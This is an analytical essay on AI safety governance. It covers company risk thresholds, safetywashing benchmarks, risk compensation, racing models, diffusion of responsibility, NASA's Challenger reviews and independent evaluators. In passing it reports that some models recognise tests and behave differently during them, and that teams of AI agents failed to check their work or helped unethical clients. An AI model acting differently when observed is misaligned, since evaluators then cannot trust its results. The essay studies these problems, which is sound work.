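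Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think keeping the pledge and using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They also note that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

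Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest because a bad finding no longer has such severe consequences for the company. This fits the formula, in which a lower P reduces the reward for not looking. But a finding protects people only if somebody acts on it. If P falls to zero because the company does nothing about bad findings, looking harder makes no one safer. The most useful response reduces the danger without placing a greater burden on the company than it will actually accept, and Anthropic's work on jailbreaks comes closer to that than a pause of several years.

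### OpenAI's clause on rivals, and its findings against itself

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception of its own: it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

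These conditions make it harder to use the clause quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the same update, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't make clear how much assurance safeguards have to provide. The critique also singles out the cyber threshold as a concern.

The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The company does not seem to have published the rewritten framework it was working on in August or announced any adjustment under the clause.

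OpenAI has also reached conclusions that a company avoiding bad news would not have. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability as a precaution, although it lacked definitive proof that the model had reached that level. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

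The second finding disrupted OpenAI's work. While OpenAI was still assessing Astra, it paused many projects involving the model and other cyber research until they could meet a tougher security standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it had also stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, though the Hugging Face break-in contributed to those decisions.

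These declarations are evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which companies never make findings that would be damaging to them. They don't refute the version in the formula, because P was moderate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards at the Critical level, not an indefinite halt, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the declaration. H had probably also risen. After the break-in in July, OpenAI would have found it hard to deny that its models were dangerous hackers, and another attack by a model it had called safe would have been very damaging. Customers also learn from a finding of dangerous capability that a model is powerful, which may offset some of the damage to the company. The declarations don't show whether OpenAI or anyone else has stopped short of a test that would have led to another declaration.

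### Telling gaming from honest revision

Companies have to update their risk thresholds, or they will soon be applying rules written for older systems. A change is suspicious when a model is about to cross the threshold, the new wording saves the company money, and the stated reason would have seemed unconvincing a year earlier. Timing alone is weak evidence of gaming, because companies also learn the most about a threshold as they approach it.

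Anthropic's change of May 14, 2025, is hard to judge because it may have been both convenient and correct. About a week before activating the ASL-3 protections, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its security had to stop. The timing looks bad because the company would soon have to meet the standard. But the change was defensible, because the protections addressed the biological danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from jailbreaks than from theft by an employee. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and thinks it would have been unrealistic to stop them in the time available.

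Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research. The current version applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and acknowledges that it has been hard to define. This reason is coherent, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach.

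The removal of the pause pledge fits the definition of gaming less well, because Anthropic removed it openly, before reaching the later levels, and explained why. Gaming would have meant keeping the pledge and finding that no model ever triggered it. People can reasonably object that the removal leaves them less protected, or that the company should have kept its word, but those objections are not about gaming.

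Outsiders could judge revisions more easily if a company tested its current models against both the old and the new wording and published both results. A revision that changes no current model's result is less worrying than one that turns a "yes" into a "no".

Having somebody else set the threshold is a stronger protection. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), point to nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now make that decision themselves, to the benefit of their own products. Their paper is mainly about military uses and is often polemical, but the conflict of interest it describes applies to any company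 that sets its own threshold, runs the tests and decides whether it passed. Using an outside tester removes only part of the conflict if the company can choose a different one next time.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Even an independently set threshold needs a sound measurement. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI models, measured anything distinct from general ability. For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

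Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with it. A developer could therefore improve its result by building a bigger model and present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. Two common ways of testing whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave opposite impressions, because one also gives higher scores for accuracy. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe.

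Suppose a new model scores 75 on a safety benchmark where its predecessor scored 60, and the usual relationship with capability predicts 73. Only two of the 15 points could reflect additional safety work. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly a benchmark's scores correlate with capability and designing benchmarks whose scores don't simply rise with it. An improvement that comes from capability still has value, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better however it got there. But it would be a mistake to credit safety research for that improvement, or to assume that dangers the benchmark doesn't cover have shrunk as well. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures safety, because a bad test's scores may not correlate with anything.

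Their results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and the specific correlations may have changed since. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) later reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, so some reported differences may be due to chance. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that developers continue to introduce benchmarks that then become "gamed, and saturated".

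A newer problem is that some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it, so a score can mislead even if nobody at the company has tried to improve it. When Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

### A proposed limit on capability

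OpenAI's leaders have proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, reported in December 2026, a company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. Because the standards would apply to everyone, a cautious company would lose less to its rivals by stopping to gather that evidence. OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

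The proposal would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

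A company close to a perplexity limit could focus on improving its model's reasoning and make the model much more capable without passing the limit. The other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would have to detect this, and they would need to be specified as carefully as perplexity.

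## Greater risk-taking when people feel protected

A company that must have adequate safeguards before it releases a powerful model has a reason to build them. Once it has them, it can release a model that it would otherwise have held back. People who feel better protected often take more risk, and this risk compensation can be sensible. A climber with a good rope may reasonably try a harder route, but if the route is hard enough, the climb will be more dangerous than before.

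### Choosing a speed

Economists treat this as a choice of speed. A driver, a team or a company picks the speed v that maximizes

B(v) − p(v, s) × L

A person or organization with an amount of protection s chooses a speed v. Going at that speed brings a benefit B(v) and a chance p(v, s) of an accident, from which they would suffer a loss L. They speed up until going slightly faster would add as much expected loss as benefit.

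Better protection leads people to go faster only if it reduces the *extra* risk that comes with extra speed. If a measure removes the same amount of risk at every speed, it gives them no reason to speed up. If a reviewer can properly check five software releases a week but not ten, the team has a reason to stay at five.

For total risk to rise, the response has to be much larger. The additional speed must add more risk than the protection removed at the old speed:

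(∂p/∂v) × (dv/ds) > −∂p/∂s

Suppose that each software release has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs the team $1 million, or $10,000 in expected loss. The team keeps adding releases until the next one is worth no more than that, which happens at five a week. A new automatic test then halves the chance of an outage to 0.5% per release. The team's response depends on how quickly the value of further releases falls:

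| Value of one more release (thousands of dollars) | Releases a week, before and after | Weekly chance of an outage, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 − 2v | 5 → 7.5 | 5% → 3.75% |
| 15 − v | 5 → 10 | 5% → 5% |
| 12.5 − v/2 | 5 → 15 | 5% → 7.5% |

If the team had stayed at five releases, the chance would have fallen to 2.5%. The extra releases cancel half of that improvement in the first row (a partial offset) and all of it in the second. In the third row, the team ends up with more outages than before because it more than doubled its releases when the risk of each one halved.

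People respond to the protection they believe they have. If the test catches nothing but the first team trusts it, the team makes 7.5 releases a week at the old risk of 1% each, and the weekly chance of an outage rises from 5% to 7.5%. A useless measure can therefore do harm by making people more confident. Similarly, drivers who don't know their car doors contain steel beams are unlikely to drive less carefully because of them.

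### Peltzman's claim and Wilde's

In 1968 the American government issued 29 safety standards for cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had traded the added safety for what he called "driving intensity", and that the standards had not reduced highway deaths. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the idea of risk compensation in HIV prevention, notes that later research showed his results to be wrong. But his reasoning does not depend on those results, and it is compatible with any row of the table, because he predicted that drivers would compensate to some degree and the amount has to be measured.

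The psychologist Gerald Wilde went much further. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk people are willing to accept. ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this level to the setting on a thermostat. The temperature in a house may drift, but it returns to the setting until somebody changes it. According to Wilde's theory, smokers would smoke twice as many cigarettes if each were half as deadly.

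Under Wilde's theory, then, only the second row of the table is possible in the long run. Better brakes and wider roads would not improve safety for long, and safety programmes would have to change how much risk people want to take, for example by rewarding accident-free work. The encyclopaedia concedes that such rewards lead to under-reporting, but says this is limited to minor accidents.

The theory is about accidents per hour of exposure or per head of population, so a fall in deaths per kilometre driven doesn't refute it. But American road deaths per head also fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012. A defender of the theory could reply that people's target level of risk had fallen too, but that reply would fit any figures unless someone measured the target separately from the accidents.

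Wilde said that road-safety research had validated his theory. O'Neill and Williams, who worked for an American institute that studies road safety for insurers, flatly denied this in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*. In support of the theory, Hoyes and colleagues reported in *Risk homeostasis theory* that drivers in a simulator overcompensated in some of their behaviour when the risk changed. However, nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and overcompensating in one kind of behaviour does not mean that total risk returns to a fixed level.

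### Taxis, reflector posts and seat belts

A trial in Munich tested Wilde's theory by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The brakes had done well in earlier tests, but the cabs that had them were in about as many accidents as the others. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, identifies six ways the drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

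Random assignment rules out the possibility that reckless drivers chose the better brakes. It doesn't prove that compensation cancelled the benefit, because the brakes may help less in traffic than on a test track. The British transport research organization TRL found more accidents among older men and women driving cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that many people could not benefit from the system even if they understood it. In Munich, the accident data came from 1981 to 1983, but the careless driving was observed in 1985 and 1986.

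An early evaluation by the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found that cars with anti-lock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often. Faster driving could explain the increase, as could swerving, since these brakes let a driver steer during an emergency stop.

Finnish researchers found clearer signs of a full offset when they tested reflector posts, which make the edge of a road easier to see at night. They randomly chose 548 kilometres of highway to receive the posts and compared them with 586 kilometres without them. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and the accident rate per kilometre driven did not fall.

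Seat belts, by contrast, do not seem to have made drivers more careless. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every American state between 1983 and 1997. They reasoned that more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would die if belts made drivers careless, because belts do nothing to protect them. They found that belt use significantly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among everyone else.

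Some earlier studies had found that drivers compensated for seat belts by driving less carefully. Cohen and Einav had another explanation for this finding: people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't change how anyone drives. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav looked at changes in belt use that followed new laws, and the apparent harm to people outside cars was no longer significant.

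Their result doesn't rule out some compensation. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside them, and a small effect is harder to detect in the smaller group. But any extra crashes would have killed people in cars as well, and deaths in cars still fell. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* lists a later study by Anderson and colleagues (2023) as a successful replication. That study linked the laws that police could enforce most easily with 5% to 9% fewer deaths in cars.

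Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. The gap may exist because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and probably have fewer crashes anyway, so it is not necessarily evidence of compensation.

Direct observation of drivers supports the same conclusion. When Newfoundland enforced a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers compared speed, following distance and two other driving habits in both provinces and found similar changes in each, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways.

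Some people may compensate more than others. In one experiment, people who did not normally wear seat belts drove faster and closer to the car in front when they had to wear one. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a 2023 study from Israel, linked safety systems with more speeding tickets, but only where there were also parking tickets. The researchers took parking tickets as a sign that a driver tends to break rules. The study did not assign the systems at random, so drivers with and without them may have differed in other ways.

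The type of measure probably also affects how much people compensate. Reflector posts let a driver go faster with the same effort and get home sooner, whereas a seat belt makes no difference to the journey unless there is a crash. Across many kinds of safety measure, researchers usually find that compensation offsets less than half of the direct benefit. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023), a review of helmet research, likewise concluded that the protection from helmets probably outweighs any change in how people ride.

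### Rivals who deploy sooner

Unlike most drivers, competitors are trying to beat each other, so when one speeds up, caution can put the others at a greater disadvantage. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to use a new technology for strategic advantage. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race but the most likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then use it without risk, unless its rival has already won.

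In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back from using it. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use it.

Suppose safety research reduces that chance from 22% to 15%. If one state starts ahead and the example's other values stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. The 4% assumes that the states settle on the safest behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon. Further safety improvements lower the risk of disaster, but even if they cut the 15% to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the race would still end in disaster about 5% of the time.

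This result depends on several assumptions. The states are cautious to begin with, so they have room to become bolder. The safety improvement applies to the most powerful version, and deploying that version always improves a state's chance of winning. The model has only a few levels of capability, so a small improvement in safety can cause a large jump in the capability that states deploy. More hostile states may already be using their most powerful versions, in which case making those versions safer reduces the total risk. Safety research can therefore do the most good among the most reckless competitors.

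A related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues applies the same trade-off to AI companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies respond by building more capable and riskier systems. Once more capability becomes prohibitively expensive, any further safety improvement reduces risk. It adds that total risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions, an outcome it calls "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Losing some or all of the safety benefit is therefore a more realistic concern than a net increase in risk.

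Other models suggest that competition affects risk-taking even when safety technology does not change. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race. It tests whether people gamble when they are losing, not whether they gamble because a safety measure protects them.

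In all of these models, the competitors know the odds. An AI company doesn't know whether its chance of causing a disaster is 22% or 15%, so its decision may depend more on how safe its managers feel.

### Earlier releases and longer sessions

OpenAI's framework let it release GPT-6 Astra only with sufficient safeguards. Such safeguards are meant to make release possible, so releasing the model with them is not in itself evidence of risk compensation. Risk compensation would mean that the safeguards led OpenAI to accept more risk than it would have accepted without them. With weaker safeguards, OpenAI might have released the model anyway because of commercial pressure, or it might have kept the model in the laboratory. OpenAI has not published anything that shows which it would have done.

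The cybersecurity tests of 2026 are a better example of people relying on protection they did not have. Anthropic would presumably not have run its hacking tests the same way if it had known the test network was open to the internet. The case resembles that of the team with the useless test, except that the damage was to other companies' systems.

It is harder to tell whether the longer unattended sessions that followed automated approval in Claude Code reflect risk compensation. Some of the increase would occur even if developers felt no safer, because they get fewer approval prompts. Risk compensation would mean that they also gave Claude more work, or riskier work, because they trusted the classifier. The Gusto engineer does the opposite by still approving changes to live infrastructure by hand.

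Use could increase greatly without cancelling the safety benefit. If the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands and human reviewers missed 86%, as in Anthropic's experiment, Claude would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under human review. Longer sessions may also increase the damage from each command that gets through. If the number of dangerous commands attempted doubled, each one that got through would have to do about four times as much damage to cancel the benefit.

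Extra use can be the purpose of a safety measure. Developers want to get more done, just as drivers want to get home sooner. But L covers only the losses of whoever chooses the speed. In the first row of the table, going from five releases a week to 7.5 earns the team an extra $6,250 a week after its own expected losses. If each outage also costs outsiders $1 million that the team doesn't pay, the extra releases cost outsiders an expected $12,500 a week, twice what the team gains.

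Those outsiders are still better off than before the team introduced the test, because the weekly chance of an outage has fallen from 5% to 3.75%. That is half the reduction they would have had if the team had stayed at five releases. If the team also had to pay for the outsiders' losses, each release would again have an expected cost of $10,000, and the team would stay at five.

### The "alignment backfire" experiments

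*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) applies Wilde's theory to language models themselves. It reports four studies totaling 1,584 simulated conversations among groups of AI agents. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, had noticed that some of them learn to talk convincingly about remorse without changing what they do. He suspected that safety instructions might have a similar effect on AI models.

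In the first study, Fukui varied how many of the ten agents in a group were instructed to behave ethically. He scored the conversations on an index of "collective pathology", which covers group behaviour such as suppressing dissent. As more agents received the instructions, the score fell by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by about 0.8 in Japanese. He calls this reversal "alignment backfire".

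The second study extended the experiment to 16 languages. The instructions helped as expected in eight. In the other eight, they worsened the score in some and had no clear effect in the rest. A further study compared three families of models. The benefit in English appeared in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

Fukui compares the reversal to risk homeostasis, but the experiments do not test that theory. In Wilde's theory, drivers notice that they are safer, want something that extra risk can give them, and adjust their behavior until they reach a level of risk they accept. Fukui did not measure whether any agent noticed that it was better protected, had a target level of risk, or took more risk to gain something. The simulations show that the same kind of instruction can have different effects in different languages, but this might simply reflect how the models learned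 those languages.

The paper also misdescribes part of the older evidence. It says Peltzman found in 1975 that mandatory seat-belt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, but no American state had such a law until December 1984, as Cohen and Einav point out.

The experiments included no managers, deadlines, customers, competitors or product release decisions, so they are not evidence about organizations. They also tested only instructions given in a prompt, which is one of the ways developers try to make models safe. The results are still a reason for a company that has tested its safety instructions in English to test them again, on the same model, in each language its customers use.

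## Safety teams, auditors and incident reports: who takes responsibility

People can also become less careful because they think safety is someone else's job. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. When more people could deal with a problem, each feels less obliged to. If an organization appoints a safety team or a second reviewer, everyone else may check less, just as Sagan expected extra guards to shirk.

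### Why each person does less

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in New York talk to each other over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of a person who seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

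The victim, though, only needs one person to act. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them helps. For two listeners at 62%, the figure is 86%. The extra listeners made each person much less likely to help but left the victim about as likely to get help as with one listener. Five reviewers who behaved like these students would provide about as much protection as one reviewer working alone, at the cost of five salaries.

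The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) showed how this can happen even if everyone involved is rational. In his model, each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts pays a cost c. If they decide separately and in the same way,

Chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

Suppose a person loses one-fifth as much by speaking up as they gain if the problem is fixed. Someone who knows that nobody else can speak up will always do it. With two people, both stay silent 4% of the time, and with ten, all stay silent about 17% of the time. In this model, everyone knows about the danger and is equally able to stop it. A safety team usually knows more than its colleagues and has a duty to act, so creating one can still help.

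### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. The study did not include human employees.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. But 28 of the patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In a second task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract many views, although the most popular articles were mostly false.

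Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Claude Mythos Preview than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone or how a team behaved on a different task.

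In a third set of tests, the agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent. The gap was smaller for most other models.

On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Each coding agent tended to stick to its own part. Developers often want agents to stay within their instructions, but here that meant no agent looked after the whole program.

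Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The researchers had more success with a designated safety lead, a coding agent who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. They also tried a safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models:

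| Arrangement | Sepsis: more cases caught | Share of the sepsis gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing | Recommender: less misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The lead and the document seem to have helped in different ways on the sepsis task. Controlling for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it removes about three-quarters of the lead's estimated benefit but almost none of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious within their own parts of the program.

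This explanation is less certain than the gains. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, but not the testing and fixing, and used another AI model to identify those behaviours in the transcripts. On the recommender, the lead's gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and testing, noticing and fixing did not significantly explain any of the gains. Combining the two measures has the best support because it was the most reliable option on both programming tasks.

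In the experiment, responsibility became diffuse when the manager divided the work, and adding a safety lead largely reversed this on the sepsis task. The results do not show that creating a safety role makes others careless. The other agents may have checked less once there was a lead, but the published figures show only whether *any* agent in a team ran a test. Anthropic made all the models and supported the research through its fellowship programme. Employees worry about promotion and about annoying colleagues, so a human safety lead may find it harder than an AI one to rewrite other people's work.

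### NASA's silent safety program

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The presidential commission that investigated, led by William Rogers, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". Its members had noticed that no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony.

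The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference that it was too cold to fly. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth of his on flight safety. At the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director whose engineers he was supposed to check.

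In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1990) described a dilemma in NASA's safety oversight. NASA's outside safety panel was fairly independent but relied on the agency to tell it what was going wrong. Safety staff inside NASA could learn more but depended on the agency for their budgets and careers. A safety team that moves further from a project gains independence but may lose the information and contacts that let it influence decisions.

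NASA set up a separate safety office after the Challenger accident in 1986. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, which a piece of foam had damaged during launch. Investigators found that safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam but had not challenged the conclusion that it was harmless. The shuttle programme also continued to pay for much of the safety work.

### How formal reviews made damage look acceptable

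In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan explains how NASA came to accept a problem with the shuttle's O-ring seals that had been known for years. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the seals, which the design did not allow for. They ran tests, concluded that a seal could survive worse damage, and noted that a second seal served as a backup. NASA accepted their analysis at the formal review before the next flight.

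When later flights caused more damage, engineers compared it with the damage earlier reviews had accepted instead of with the original design. In 1985, gas eroded a backup seal too, and the flights continued. Vaughan calls this *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet.

In the reviews, engineers had to defend their conclusions at several levels of management, but each approval became a reason for the next. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected that the same engineers had repeatedly certified the seals and now lacked the numerical evidence that reviews normally required. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Vaughan attributes the disaster mostly to people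 following the rules.

The reviews did not weaken the Challenger shuttle's seals, so they helped cause the accident only if, without that history of approvals, managers would have grounded the shuttle earlier or listened to the engineers. That seems likely but can't be proved.

The engineers did object, so giving people permission to object would not have been enough. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the organization needs to have agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. Silicon Valley Bank had made no such agreement, and when its risk staff ran a test that showed the danger of rising interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

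The teams that keep large websites running offer a better example. They agree in advance with managers on how much failure is tolerable, and if a product uses up this "error budget", new features have to wait. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. Kroll and colleagues think this works partly because the company itself loses money during an outage. Where a company has no such financial reason to care about safety, they expect that the pressure will have to come from outside.

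An official critic who lacks information, independence or influence may be of little value. In experiments on group discussion, people assigned to play devil's advocate have little effect if the others see the dissent as a formality.

### Auditors chosen by the factories they inspect

Outside auditors still have a conflict of interest if the organization they inspect chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

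The researchers randomly placed about half of the trial's 473 factories under new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams later repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit, like the ambulance times in England. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions.

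The old audits could have increased pollution if the regulator would otherwise have inspected the factories itself. The trial didn't test this, because every factory had some kind of audit. It also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. And honest reports worked where the regulator could punish a factory, or even close it.

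### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which technology companies agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and lets companies choose their own auditors.

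Anthropic has made further progress on its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic believes evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, fits that principle less well. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is big enough not to need the fee, but a harsh report could damage a profitable partnership. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory.

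OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors differ a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of who controls what:

- OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for confidential information to be removed.
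- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The board committee would see findings about such a model, but the public would not. Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

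Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes terms that let OpenAI remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages.

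METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than an audit.

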